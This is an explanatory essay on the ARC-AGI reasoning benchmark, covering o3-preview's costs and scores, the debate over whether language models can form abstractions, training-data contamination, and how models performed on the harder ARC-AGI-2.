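The first price follows from the $6,677 cost of the public run with six samples, which Willison recorded on the day of the announcement. In March 2025, the foundation switched to the price of o1-pro, which *Benchmarking Costs Climb* gives as $600 per million output tokens. News reports rounded the result. *OpenAI's o3 costs way, way more than you think* (Gülen, 2025) described a rise from about $3,000 to about $30,000 per task, and Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* gave the original estimate as $3,400. In December 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of o3-pro, which was $80 per million output tokens when Willison wrote about the model's release.

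One entry in ARC Prize's table doesn't match the latest price. At $80 per million tokens, the 111 million tokens of the public run with six samples would cost $8,880, or about $22 per task, but the table lists $66,772, or $167 per task. The listed total is ten times Willison's $6,677, so it is almost certainly left over from the March revision.

Willison estimated that the public run with 1,024 samples cost $1.15 million. He multiplied the smaller run's cost, $6,677, by 172, the ratio of computation that ARC Prize had announced. But the published token count for the larger run is only 86 times that of the smaller run, which implies a cost of about $570,000 at the same price per token.

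These figures are hypothetical retail prices, not what OpenAI spent on chips and electricity, and they depend heavily on which model's price is used. According to Willison, the ordinary version of o3 cost a tenth as much as o3-pro from June 2025. At that price, the semi-private run with 1,024 samples would cost $456 per task, one seventy-fifth of the March estimate for the same tokens.

Solving a task this way was still expensive, since ARC Prize said it could pay a person roughly $5 to do it. ARC Prize's official ranking, the *Leaderboard*, includes only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. The run with 1,024 samples exceeded that limit at every price, so the best-known score from December 2024 is missing from the ranking.

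### The o3 that OpenAI released

Customers could not use o3-preview. The model that OpenAI released as o3 in April 2025 did much worse on the semi-private set. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. This setting controls how long the model reasons. At medium effort, o3 returned answers to only 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong.

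OpenAI confirmed that the released model was different from o3-preview. It could read images as well as text, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. Customers could not buy as much test-time compute as the testers had used in December. OpenAI had trained o3-preview on three-quarters of ARC's public training tasks, but said that it had not trained the released model on ARC directly. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributed to the lower score.

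ARC Prize could not score the high-effort setting at first, because the model returned answers for only 37 of the 100 tasks. It solved 82% of those, but that figure would have overstated its performance. Answers returned sooner were more often correct, and the tasks without answers tended to be ones that the model also failed at lower effort. Counting the missing tasks as wrong would have given a score of about 30%, lower than the model's score at low effort.

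The trouble was partly technical. ARC Prize explained in its June 2025 article that its software waited for each complete answer in a single request, and long answers repeatedly exceeded the time limit. By then it had a usable result for high effort, 60.8% at $0.50 per task. The more expensive o3-pro scored slightly lower, 59.3% at $4.16 per task.

Language models on sale in mid-2025 thus reached about 60% on ARC, roughly level with the average online worker, not 87.5%.

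### From 87.5% to 98.5%

Commercially available models took about a year to catch up with o3-preview. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reported about 68% for xAI's Grok 4 and 65.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5. In November 2025, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* recorded 75% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 87.5% for a preview of Gemini 3 Deep Think, the same score o3-preview had reached with 1,024 samples.

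The first verified score above 90% came on 11 December 2025, when OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported 90.5% for GPT-5.2 Pro, the most capable version of the new model. "Verified" means that ARC Prize itself had tested the model on the semi-private tasks. This score also rounds up to 91%, so a mention of 91% on ARC without a date or a set of tasks could refer to either result.

On 100 tasks, the three-point difference between 87.5% and 90.5% could easily be due to chance, so the scores alone don't show that GPT-5.2 Pro was better at ARC than o3-preview. The drop in cost is much clearer. OpenAI said GPT-5.2 Pro was roughly 390 times cheaper, which implies about $12 per task. That factor is based on the price ARC Prize had adopted for o3-preview one day earlier. With the March 2025 price it would have been about 2,900, and with the original price about 290.

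Costs then fell much further. In July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 89.0% at $0.02 per task. The main steps were:

| Date | Model | Semi-private score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | $27 |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| June 2025 | o3, high effort | 60.8% | $0.50 |
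| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 65.7% | $0.51 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | about $12 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 89.0% | $0.02 |

The listed cost of a score in the high eighties fell by a factor of roughly 200,000 in 19 months. Pricing o3-preview like the ordinary o3 of June 2025 still gives a factor of more than 20,000. The comparison covers the cost of answering but not of training, and newer models may have had more practice on such puzzles. Even so, the objection that a machine could match people on ARC only at an absurd price no longer holds, since $0.02 is far less than the $5 ARC Prize quoted for a person.

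The best score is now 98.5%. ARC Prize's *Results*, which runs to 20 November 2026, has ten entries with that score, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Google's Gemini 4 models and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Fable 5 had already reached it in June. Since models from three companies all fall 1.5 points short, they may be failing the same one or two tasks, perhaps because those tasks are ambiguous or contain a mistake. Outsiders can't check this because the tasks are secret.

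The public tasks show more clearly what models still fail to solve. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) includes task-by-task results for a model that scored 97.5% on the semi-private set. At maximum effort, the model failed five of the 400 public tasks, compared with 34 for o3-preview. At the next setting down it failed four, and it failed the same four at maximum effort, so longer reasoning did not help with them.

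ARC-AGI-1 can no longer rank the strongest models, but it still separates weaker ones. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, released in October 2026, scored 22.7%, which is lower than the standard version of o1 scored almost two years earlier.

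## Did language models overturn the claim, or did a new kind of system?

People who accept the high ARC scores still disagree about what the scores refute. François Chollet and Mike Knoop, the founders of ARC Prize, think that models like GPT-4 could never have reached such scores and that o3 succeeded because it works differently. On this view, the 2023 sceptics were right about the models they tested. Ryan Greenblatt and others think those models already had some of the ability needed, and that o3 is a language model that makes better use of it. The dispute depends partly on how o3 works and partly on what counts as a language model.

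### "Memorize, fetch, apply"

In June 2024, on the day they launched their prize, Chollet and Knoop explained their view to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. Chollet described a language model as a large store of small programs learned from human text. Given a question, he said, the model retrieves a stored program that fits and applies it to the new values. His example was the Caesar cipher, which disguises a message by shifting every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. He said that language models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common in online examples, but not nine. One algorithm covers every shift, so he concluded that the models had memorised particular cases.

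Chollet contrasted this with building a new program on the spot from pieces of old ones, which he thought ARC required. A model may have seen "copy a cell" and "repeat until the edge" many times, but to solve the invented task with the downward lines, it still has to combine them into a rule that fits the two examples. He said larger models acquire more skills but do not get better at building new programs. In his view, GPT-4 had "the same degree of generalization" as its predecessors.

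In December 2024 he applied the same account to o3 in ARC Prize's report on the test. He wrote that "memorize, fetch, apply" can produce any level of skill, given suitable training data, but cannot cope with novelty. ARC scores had risen only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results," he wrote, and concluded that "architecture is everything".

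Chollet thought o3 had gained the missing ability to recombine what it had learned. He suggested that it searches among chains of thought, which act as programs written in ordinary language, and that a second model evaluates how promising they are. He compared this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which explores a tree of possible moves and uses a neural network to evaluate positions. He made clear that he was speculating.

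Later results support part of his diagnosis. In June 2025 ARC Prize listed 5.5% for xAI's Grok 3 and 4.4% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, neither of which reasoned at length before answering. Grok 3 Mini, a smaller model that did, scored 16.5% at its low setting. Making models newer and larger was evidently not enough without also changing how they were trained or used.

His explanation of the low scores was too simple, however. He told Patel that language models could read ARC's small grids without much trouble and struggled mainly because the tasks were unfamiliar. As evidence, he said that models fine-tuned on some tasks could solve small variations of them. But Xu and colleagues' tests with horizontal and vertical objects had already shown that GPT-4 could fail a task because it had trouble reading the grid.

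### The case that the ability was already there

Greenblatt responded to the interview within days with his experiment in which GPT-4o wrote thousands of programs per task. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, he argued that his score of 50% makes it impossible to accept all of these claims:

1. Solving half of the ARC tasks requires at least a little learning on each one.
2. Choosing among about 6,000 programs does not count as learning.
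3. Language models never learn anything while they are answering.

Greenblatt rejected the claim that language models never learn while answering. He argued that a search through 6,000 random Python programs would fail, so GPT-4o must have used the examples in the prompt to write programs that were nearly right. He considered this learning much weaker than a person's and also blamed the low scores on GPT-4o's poor vision and careless coding.

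A model can learn from its prompt even if its weights stay fixed, because its internal activity changes as it reads, and what it has read affects what it does next. Holding a telephone number in mind for a minute is also a kind of learning, even if it leaves no lasting trace. Patel had raised a similar case with Chollet, in which Google's Gemini 1.5 learned to translate a language with fewer than 200 speakers from a dictionary and grammar book in its prompt. Chollet assumed that it had reused a template from its training data, but a template flexible enough to handle a new language is hard to tell apart from an ability to learn one.

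Another objection to Greenblatt's argument is that solving half of ARC does not require learning. ARC Prize has written that brute force without any AI can solve at least 50% of the tasks. Greenblatt acknowledged this doubt but thought it applied much less to his method, which did not rely on operations designed for ARC.

Chollet instead credited the search. A reader quoted him under Greenblatt's post as saying that generating many programs and running each one to check it is program synthesis, with the language model supplying intuition about where to look. He had already told Patel that adding a code interpreter to a language model was legitimate. On this reading, Greenblatt had confirmed Chollet's view that neural networks and program search should be combined. But GPT-4o wrote the programs, so much of the adaptation to each task must have happened in the model.

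Chollet called such combinations "neurosymbolic", meaning that they join a neural network to a system that follows explicit rules. One commenter on the post objected that if any use of Python counts as neurosymbolic, the claim that ARC needs neurosymbolic methods is of little interest. Another replied that the claim could still be refuted if a language model scored highly by receiving the puzzles as prompts and returning the answers as output.

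### How the forecasts turned out

Both sides made forecasts in June 2024, six months before OpenAI announced o3. The percentages in the table are Greenblatt's own probabilities.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Chollet doubted that a language model would score 80% within a year | o3-preview scored 87.5% in December 2024 with 1,024 samples, and 75.7% with six |
| Knoop expected ARC to take years to solve | o3-preview passed 85% in six months, but no entry in that year's contest did |
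| Optimists cited by Patel expected reinforcement learning to add deliberate reasoning within a couple of years | OpenAI released o1-preview, trained in this way, three months later |
| Greenblatt: next-generation models will substantially improve ARC scores (80%) | GPT-5 scored 65.7%, compared with 5% for GPT-4o |
| Greenblatt: his method would beat the average online worker if run on a next-generation model with much better vision (60%) | No direct test, but GPT-5 scored slightly above that average without his method |
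| Greenblatt: three engineers could beat that average with GPT-4o, given a year, $10 million of compute and permission to fine-tune it (70%) | No direct test |

Chollet's forecast failed if o3-preview is a language model. But he had hedged it, saying that a score of 80% might be possible and that one would have to look at how a system achieved it. He was particularly wary of training on millions of similar puzzles.

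The optimists' forecast was the most accurate because it got both the method and the approximate date right. Patel said they planned to reward chains of reasoning that end in correct answers, which they considered relatively straightforward. Chollet replied that this was an empirical question, but his intuition was that "this whole System 2 architecture is the hard part". System 2 is psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thinking. This ability arrived much sooner than his answer suggested, even if he was right that GPT-4 lacked it.

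He had also expected the solution to be an explicit program search guided by neural networks. Some successful systems, such as Greenblatt's and Berman's, work that way, but OpenAI's description of o3 doesn't fit that structure.

Greenblatt predicted that ARC would be one of many benchmarks that "just gets solved by scale", with suitable tools and prompting. If scale means only more training on text, the scores of Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick are evidence against his prediction. But his forecast about fine-tuning GPT-4o explicitly allowed reinforcement learning, so he was not relying on text alone. He gave the three engineers only a 35% chance of reaching 85%, with a limit of $100 per task. The closest real case, o3-preview, exceeded 85% only in a run with an estimated cost of thousands of dollars per task. OpenAI has not said which model o3-preview started from, so its result does not show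 what GPT-4o could have done.

Chollet made a better forecast in December 2024, when he wrote that o3 might score below 30% on the forthcoming ARC-AGI-2 even with a lot of computation. The released o3, which was a different model, scored 6.5% at high effort. But by July 2026, ARC Prize had verified a score of 90.4% on that test for Claude Opus 5.

### Did o3 run a search?

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes the abilities of o1, the model before o3, to reinforcement learning that teaches it to use its chain of thought productively. OpenAI hasn't published the algorithm, but a basic version works as follows. Suppose that a model writes eight chains of thought for a problem and two of them end in the correct answer. Those two receive a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the average reward is 0.25. For each chain, the training procedure changes the weights roughly in proportion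 to:

```
(reward − average reward) × gradient of log P(chain)
```

P is the probability the model assigns to the chain, and the gradient is the direction of change in the weights that raises P fastest. The two successful chains become more likely because their factor is positive (0.75), and the six failures become less likely because theirs is negative (−0.25).

If all eight chains fail, every factor is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This training therefore depends on the model already succeeding some of the time, which fits Greenblatt's view that the ability was present but unreliable. This doesn't prove his view, because many small improvements can take a model far from where it started.

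A model trained this way can search in a limited sense while writing a single chain, without an outside program to propose alternatives or choose between them. On the invented task, it might write that a coloured cell fills its column, find that the second example contradicts this, and try a rule in which lines only grow downwards. ARC Prize (2025) quotes real examples. In one, the open model QwQ 32B writes that each row might be duplicated three times, then breaks off with "Wait".

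Chollet's proposal for o3 went further, because he thought a separate model probably guided the search. His main clue was that o3-preview used tens of millions of tokens on some tasks, which he attributed to exploring an enormous number of paths. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, challenged this in his newsletter, Interconnects. He pointed out that 1,024 separate answers would account for the total, and that a simple vote among them doesn't require an evaluator or a tree of partial solutions. Lambert concluded that the simplest explanation was that o3 used o1's method on a larger scale, and that only hearsay supported the idea of a tree search.

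The OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese said much the same. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*, he described the o models as still "just" large language models trained with reinforcement learning, and attributed o3's advantage over o1 to more of that training. His account is better evidence than an outsider's inference from token counts, though OpenAI has not published enough for anyone to check it. It also covers only the model, and extra samples contributed to the test score.

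### DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero

In January 2025 DeepSeek released two reasoning models, R1 and R1-Zero, and described how it had trained them. Developers often begin by training a model to imitate examples of good reasoning, a step called supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek used this step for R1 but not for R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. Knoop reported their scores on the semi-private tasks in ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025):

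| Model | Average tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 11,000 | 14% |
| R1 | 6,000 | 15.8% |
| o1, low effort | 7,000 | 20.5% |
| o1, medium effort | 13,000 | 31% |
| o1, high effort | 22,000 | 35% |
| o3-preview, 6 samples | 335,000 | 75.7% |

Chollet had written a month earlier that o3 relied on chains of thought produced and labelled by human experts. He saw this as an important limitation, because a system like AlphaZero can learn a game without human examples. R1-Zero, which was trained without such data, scored about as well as R1, and the gap of 1.8 points could easily be due to chance. Knoop concluded that human examples are unnecessary where answers are easy to verify, though he thought they were still needed to make reasoning work across more subjects. R1-Zero's result doesn't show whether OpenAI used human examples for o3.

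Knoop labelled R1, R1-Zero and all three settings of o1 "no search". If that is right, search can't explain the whole improvement, because longer reasoning in a single chain was enough to reach 35%, seven times GPT-4o's score. He labelled o3-preview "search + sampling", but acknowledged that OpenAI's secrecy left outsiders to speculate.

The DeepSeek results show less clearly how much reinforcement learning itself contributed. R1-Zero scored 71% on a mathematics competition, compared with about 40% for DeepSeek V3, the model it was built from. Knoop's table has no ARC score for V3, so it doesn't allow the same comparison on ARC. Comparing R1-Zero with GPT-4o instead mixes the effect of the training with other differences between the two companies' models.

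### Can one chain of thought reach a high score?

In April 2025 ARC Prize wrote that typical systems with a single chain of thought seemed to reach a ceiling of about 30%. The released o3 had just scored 53% at medium effort. ARC Prize suggested that o3 might use better sampling or some other optimisation, but called this speculative. The ceiling summarised results from the few reasoning models then available, and o1 had already slightly exceeded it.

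Models from 2026 make elaborate search a much less likely general explanation. DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 scored 89.0% at $0.02 per task. Even at a very low ten cents per million tokens, that would buy only 200,000 tokens, enough for three or four samples as long as o3-preview's. The model might still have generated several shorter samples, but it can't have generated anything like 1,024 long ones.

Some solutions need hardly any written reasoning. ARC Prize (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro solved one task with 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 on the same task. Ninety-six tokens are about the length of a short paragraph, which leaves little room to explore alternatives. This is only one task, though, and it or a similar one may have been in the model's training data.

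The internal workings of the best commercial models remain secret. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC at both tested settings, but ARC Prize's results don't show whether it wrote one chain of reasoning or several. Models with public weights are easier to examine because outsiders can run them without any hidden software. LLM Stats, a website that tracks test results, lists a score of 50.3% for one such model, LongCat-Flash-Thinking, from the Chinese company Meituan. This score is weaker evidence than one verified by ARC Prize, but it also suggests that the supposed ceiling of 30% was temporary.

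### Is a reasoning model a language model?

Sources use the term "LLM" differently. Willison was unsure in December 2024 whether o3 "even qualifies as an LLM any more", because it seemed to do much more than predict the next token. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* separates "Base LLMs", which answer without extended reasoning, from "Reasoning Systems". But Knoop's article on R1 used the phrase "LLM reasoning systems".

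Greenblatt had defined "LLMs" in June 2024 as systems that rely heavily on pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, and that continue the approach of the best language models of the time. o3 fits this definition if McAleese's description is accurate. It produces its answer one token at a time, as GPT-4 does.

Reinforcement learning alone can't make o3 a new kind of system, because OpenAI had also used it to train GPT-4. OpenAI rewarded GPT-4 for answers that people preferred, and o3 for reaching correct answers after long reasoning. This change is important, and ARC Prize (2025) considers reasoning systems as significant an invention as language models, but o3 is still a language model trained in a new way.

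Chollet's use of "program synthesis" is broad enough to make his diagnosis hard to refute. He applied the term to Greenblatt's Python programs and to o3's chains of thought. In the interview he even applied it to MindsAI's fine-tuning on each puzzle, because fine-tuning assembles what the model knows into a pattern that fits the task. All three methods do adapt to the examples, but if every successful form of adaptation counts as program synthesis, the claim that ARC requires it is of little use for predicting which systems will fail.

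By the test proposed under Greenblatt's post, the evidence is against the claim that ARC needs neurosymbolic methods. Reasoning models receive the puzzles as prompts and return grids, and they now score above 90%. Commercial models could in principle run code without users seeing it. The test is therefore most conclusive for models that outsiders can run themselves, but the evidence from those is more limited.

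The two readings have different consequences for the claims of 2023:

| Claim | If o3 is a new kind of system | If o3 is a language model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 reached a certain score with a certain prompt | Stands | Stands |
| GPT-4 lacks the ability to form abstractions | Stands | Falls if it means that the ability was absent, but not if it means that it was weak |
| Language models in general lack that ability | Stands for models without this kind of reasoning | Falls |

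The evidence better supports Greenblatt on how o3 works and on what GPT-4-class models could already do. It better supports Chollet on scaling, because models that answered directly still scored around 5% in mid-2025. Those scores are consistent with a narrower claim than some researchers made in 2023, that larger models trained and prompted like GPT-4 would not have solved ARC. O3's results also don't directly refute Ma and colleagues' argument about systems trained only to predict text, because OpenAI also trained o3 to reach correct answers. But GPT-4 was not trained only to predict text either, so its low scores did not cleanly test that argument.

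## Had the systems learned to solve new puzzles, or had they learned the test?

A high ARC score is evidence of abstract reasoning only if the puzzles were new to the system that solved them. Scores can also rise for other reasons. A model may have memorised the public tasks, which have been online since 2019. Its developers may have deliberately trained it on ARC. Contestants may have adjusted their programs to a small hidden set of tasks that the organisers reused for years. The hidden tasks may also be so similar to the public ones that practising on the public tasks prepares a system for them.

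Memorised answers would inflate only scores on public tasks, such as o3-preview's 91.5%. Practice on similar puzzles could also raise scores on secret tasks, so a high score on those doesn't by itself show whether a system learned to solve new puzzles or learned the test.

### The dispute over "tuned"

ARC Prize labelled the o3 it tested in December 2024 "tuned". ARC Prize explained in a note that OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training set, or 300 of the 400 easy tasks, and had shared no more details. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it didn't know how much the ARC tasks had contributed to the score.

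The label suggested that OpenAI had prepared a special version for the test, but its staff denied this. One employee wrote that the model was fully general, that ARC tasks were a tiny fraction of its training data, and that OpenAI had done no further specialised fine-tuning on the finished model. Chollet wrote that the model had adapted to ARC through the public training set, "which is what the public training set is for".

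These statements are compatible, because OpenAI could have included ARC tasks in the training of its general model without making a separate ARC model. But they leave open how the model used the tasks. Reading 300 puzzles among a vast number of other documents would probably make little difference. Reinforcement learning on them could matter more, because the model would try each puzzle many times and receive a reward for every correct grid.

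In April 2025 ARC Prize added to the confusion by writing that the training had included 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset". Taken literally, that would be 750 tasks, at least 350 of them from the evaluation sets. The wording was probably loose, since the original note was more specific.

Training on the 300 tasks broke no rule, and contestants did the same, but it makes o3-preview's score hard to compare with those of models that were not trained on them. Still, 300 puzzles are unlikely to account for most of the score. Li, Hu and colleagues had trained a much smaller model on a far larger collection of ARC-style puzzles, and it solved only 29.1% of the public evaluation tasks by direct prediction. OpenAI said it had not trained the o3 it released in April 2025 directly on ARC, yet that model reached 60.8% on the semi-private set at high effort. ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure was likely,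 since the public tasks are widely available online.

### Comparing public and hidden scores

A model that had memorised the public evaluation tasks should do much worse on hidden tasks of similar difficulty. The size of that drop varies a great deal between systems:

| System | Public evaluation | Semi-private | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of the 2020 contest | 39% | 17% | 22 |
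| Akyürek and colleagues' combined system | 62.8% | 47.5% | 15.3 |
| o3-preview, 6 samples | 82.8% | 75.7% | 7.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct prompting | 21% | 14% | 7 |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 91.5% | 87.5% | 4 |
| GPT-4o, direct prompting | 9% | 5% | 4 |

The 2020 winner's gap shows the effect of fitting a program to the public tasks, because its author had studied 100 of them when writing its operations. The gaps for o3-preview are much smaller. The larger one, 7.1 points, is about one and a half standard errors, and may be partly due to the public set being easier. So there is little sign that o3-preview had memorised answers to the public evaluation tasks.

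However, this comparison can't detect practice that helps equally with both sets. A student who works through past exam papers does better on this year's paper, even without having seen it.

### A hidden set that contestants used for four years

The organisers used the same 100 private tasks in all the main contests from 2020 to 2024. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the organisers disclosed about 10,000 scores on this set. Each score reveals a little about the hidden tasks. If a team adds an operation for continuing diagonal patterns and its score rises from 30 to 31, the team can infer that one of the tasks probably needs that operation. After thousands of such trials, programs may suit these 100 tasks unusually well, even though no contestant has seen them.

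The semi-private set offers a rough check, because the organisers introduced it only in mid-2024 and did not use it for feedback in the offline contest. The ARChitects, who won the 2024 prize with 53.5% on the private set, scored 56.0% on the semi-private set. The 2020 winner scored 21% on the private set and 17% on the semi-private set, where it had one fewer guess. Both systems should have dropped sharply if repeated feedback had greatly inflated their private scores, so the leak doesn't explain these results, though it was a real weakness in the design.

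The organisers also worried about how many tasks brute-force search could solve. Together, the 2020 contest entries had solved 49% of the private tasks, mostly by this method, and Chollet and colleagues inferred that nearly half the tasks might be solvable by exhaustive search without efficient abstract reasoning. Pooling the entries exaggerates this somewhat, because it counts a task as solved if any one of hundreds of programs happened to contain the right operations. Still, a single search program reached 40% in 2024. By December 2024 a large combination of contest entries could reach 81%, but this is weaker evidence of brute force, because many 2024 entries used language models and test-time training.

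### "Overfitting on knowledge"

In December 2025 ARC Prize described a subtler problem, which it called "overfitting on knowledge". Normally, an overfitted model memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, so a secret test exposes the problem. But if the secret tasks come from the same pool as the public ones, a model can learn what those tasks have in common. It then does well on the secret test and worse on other kinds of puzzles.

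Suppose one public task has coloured cells that grow lines downwards, another has lines that grow sideways, and a third has lines that stop at obstacles. A hidden task might combine sideways growth with obstacles. A model that has practised thousands of variations on the public tasks only has to recognise which familiar elements are present, while someone seeing such a puzzle for the first time has to work out that the cells grow lines.

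ARC-AGI-1 was open to this kind of practice. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the benchmark, reports that most of its tasks need only one or two reasoning steps and that the types of transformation follow statistical regularities. Vakde writes in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that every concept needed for the evaluation tasks also appears in the training tasks. This is partly by design, since Chollet meant the training set to teach the basic ideas.

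Chollet had avoided using an automatic puzzle generator because it would give developers unlimited practice material, but others later supplied such material. In their report on the 2024 contest, Chollet and colleagues describe Re-ARC, a program by Michael Hodel that produces endless new instances of the 400 training tasks, and a separate collection of 400,000 ARC-like tasks. Keeping the test tasks secret gives little protection against a system that has practised on so many similar ones.

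ARC Prize's evidence that commercial models have learned from ARC material comes from its tests of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt presented the grids as arrays of digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid". Both colour codes match ARC's files. Even given the ten colours, a model matching them to digits at random would get both codes right only one time in 90, so it had almost certainly learned them from ARC material.

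A model could know the colour codes without knowing the answers, though, just as a person who had once browsed the ARC website might know the codes and still have to work out each rule. The foundation could not tell whether AI companies had trained on ARC material intentionally or had collected it along with everything else. It also acknowledged in *ARC Prize 2025* that it couldn't quantify how much the models had benefited. It still credited reasoning systems with "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some real ability to handle unfamiliar problems.

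Measuring how much a model gained from training on ARC-like puzzles would require comparing it with a copy trained without them. For commercial models, only the companies could make that comparison, so outsiders had to look for other evidence, such as how the models did on different puzzles.

### Harder puzzles in the same format

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, comes closest to such a test. It keeps the coloured grids, the few examples and the two guesses, but its tasks are new and more complex. Chollet and colleagues began work on it in late 2021, so it was not a hasty response to o3.

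Most ARC-AGI-1 tasks have one main rule, such as "objects fall down". An ARC-AGI-2 task usually has several, and they affect one another. In one example, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects outside it and fit each object into the hole of the same shape. In other tasks, each step depends on the result of the previous one, or a mark in the grid determines which rule applies.

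The invented task with growing lines could be turned into one of these. The cells might grow their lines in the order of their colour codes, with each line stopping where it meets an earlier one. A blue cell in the corner might reverse the direction. None of these rules is difficult, but a solver who misses one or applies them in the wrong order gets the wrong grid.

The designers also tried to close the loopholes of the first version. They compared the candidate tasks and treated two as redundant if one program would probably solve both. They preferred newly written tasks for the two hidden sets, one semi-private and one private, which have 120 tasks each. During a contest, teams see their scores on the semi-private set, but the private set decides the final ranking. A team therefore can't learn about the private tasks by submitting hundreds of versions of its program.

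### How people did on ARC-AGI-2

The foundation had no large human study of its own for the first version. For the second, it tested 407 people in conference rooms, up to 34 at a time, between November 2024 and May 2025. They earned $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. They made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids and solved 62%. Their occupation, programming skill and self-reported experience with puzzles were not clearly related to their results.

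Chollet and colleagues kept a task only if at least two people had solved one or more of its test grids within two tries. On those tasks, people solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, or 75% when averaged by task. The often repeated claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 follows from this selection and doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100%. The 66% may slightly understate people's ability, because viewing a task for more than five seconds counted as an attempt, even if the person then skipped it.

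The average time per task was 2.7 minutes. *ARC-AGI-3* gives a longer average, about five minutes, which it describes as ten times the average for ARC-AGI-1. Accuracy was still about the same as the 64% that online workers, given three guesses, had achieved on the first version's public evaluation tasks. The two groups differed in pay and setting, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people handled the extra complexity mainly by taking longer.

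### The collapse

AI systems did not cope at all. By mid-May 2025 these were the results on the two semi-private sets:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| o3, medium effort | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| The ARChitects' 2024 entry | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| o4-mini, medium effort | 41.8% | 2.4% |
| Winner of the 2020 contest | 17.0% | 1.6% |

A score of 3% is three or four tasks out of 120. Chollet and colleagues don't treat scores below 5% as meaningful, so on ARC-AGI-2 the scores of the best systems tested by mid-May 2025 were indistinguishable from that of a 2020 program that used no language model. The o3 in the table is the released model. Its 3% isn't directly comparable with o3-preview's 87.5%, because the two are different models and used very different amounts of computation.

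One could take the drop as proof that the models had only learned ARC-AGI-1. But the new puzzles were harder as well as new, and harder puzzles would cause a steep drop even for a model that had never practised. Suppose that an ARC-AGI-2 task consists of five steps, that each step is as hard as an ARC-AGI-1 task, and that one mistake ruins the grid. A model that solves a share p of ARC-AGI-1 tasks should then solve this share of ARC-AGI-2:

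```
p × p × p × p × p = p^5
```

For o3 at medium effort, 0.53 to the fifth power is 4%. The formula also comes fairly close for models in the 2026 results that ARC Prize lists:

| ARC-AGI-1 score | Predicted ARC-AGI-2 score | Actual ARC-AGI-2 scores |
|---|---|---|
| 53% to 54% | 4% | 3% (o3), 10.3% (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) |
| 74% | 22% | 23.5% (Beam 1.0) |
| 87.5% | 51% | 42.4% (Qwen3.8-27B), 67.1% (Grok 4.6) |
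| 94.5% | 75% | 60.4% (Kimi K3) to 78.1% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017) |
| 98.5% | 93% | 89.2% to 95.8% (ten entries) |

This model is crude, because real tasks vary in length and difficulty and the number five was chosen to fit the scores. But it shows that a fall from 53% to 3% could happen without any memorisation, because small error rates compound over several steps. It also shows that an ARC-AGI-1 score of 87.5% is a poor guide to performance on harder puzzles. Qwen3.8-27B and Grok 4.6 both have exactly that score, but they are 25 points apart on ARC-AGI-2.

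The small networks trained almost entirely on ARC puzzles give another reason to doubt that the drop shows the systems had learned the test. If it did, these networks should have fallen furthest, but they kept about a sixth of their original scores, while o3 kept about an eighteenth. The Tiny Recursive Model went from 45% to 8%, and Vakde's network, which trains from scratch in an hour and a half, went from 44% to 7%. However, the small networks had an advantage. Vakde's, for example, trains on the example pairs of the evaluation puzzles before answering them, so it gets some practice with the new kinds of rule.

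The collapse does establish that ARC-AGI-1 stopped far short of the limits of human reasoning. Chollet and colleagues admit this, noting that people at the higher end of the intelligence range could solve over 97% of it without much effort. By early 2025, reasoning models could find and apply a short rule but couldn't yet keep track of several interacting ones.

### The recovery

That limitation did not last long. These are some of the best results at successive dates:

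| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3, medium effort | 2.9% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |

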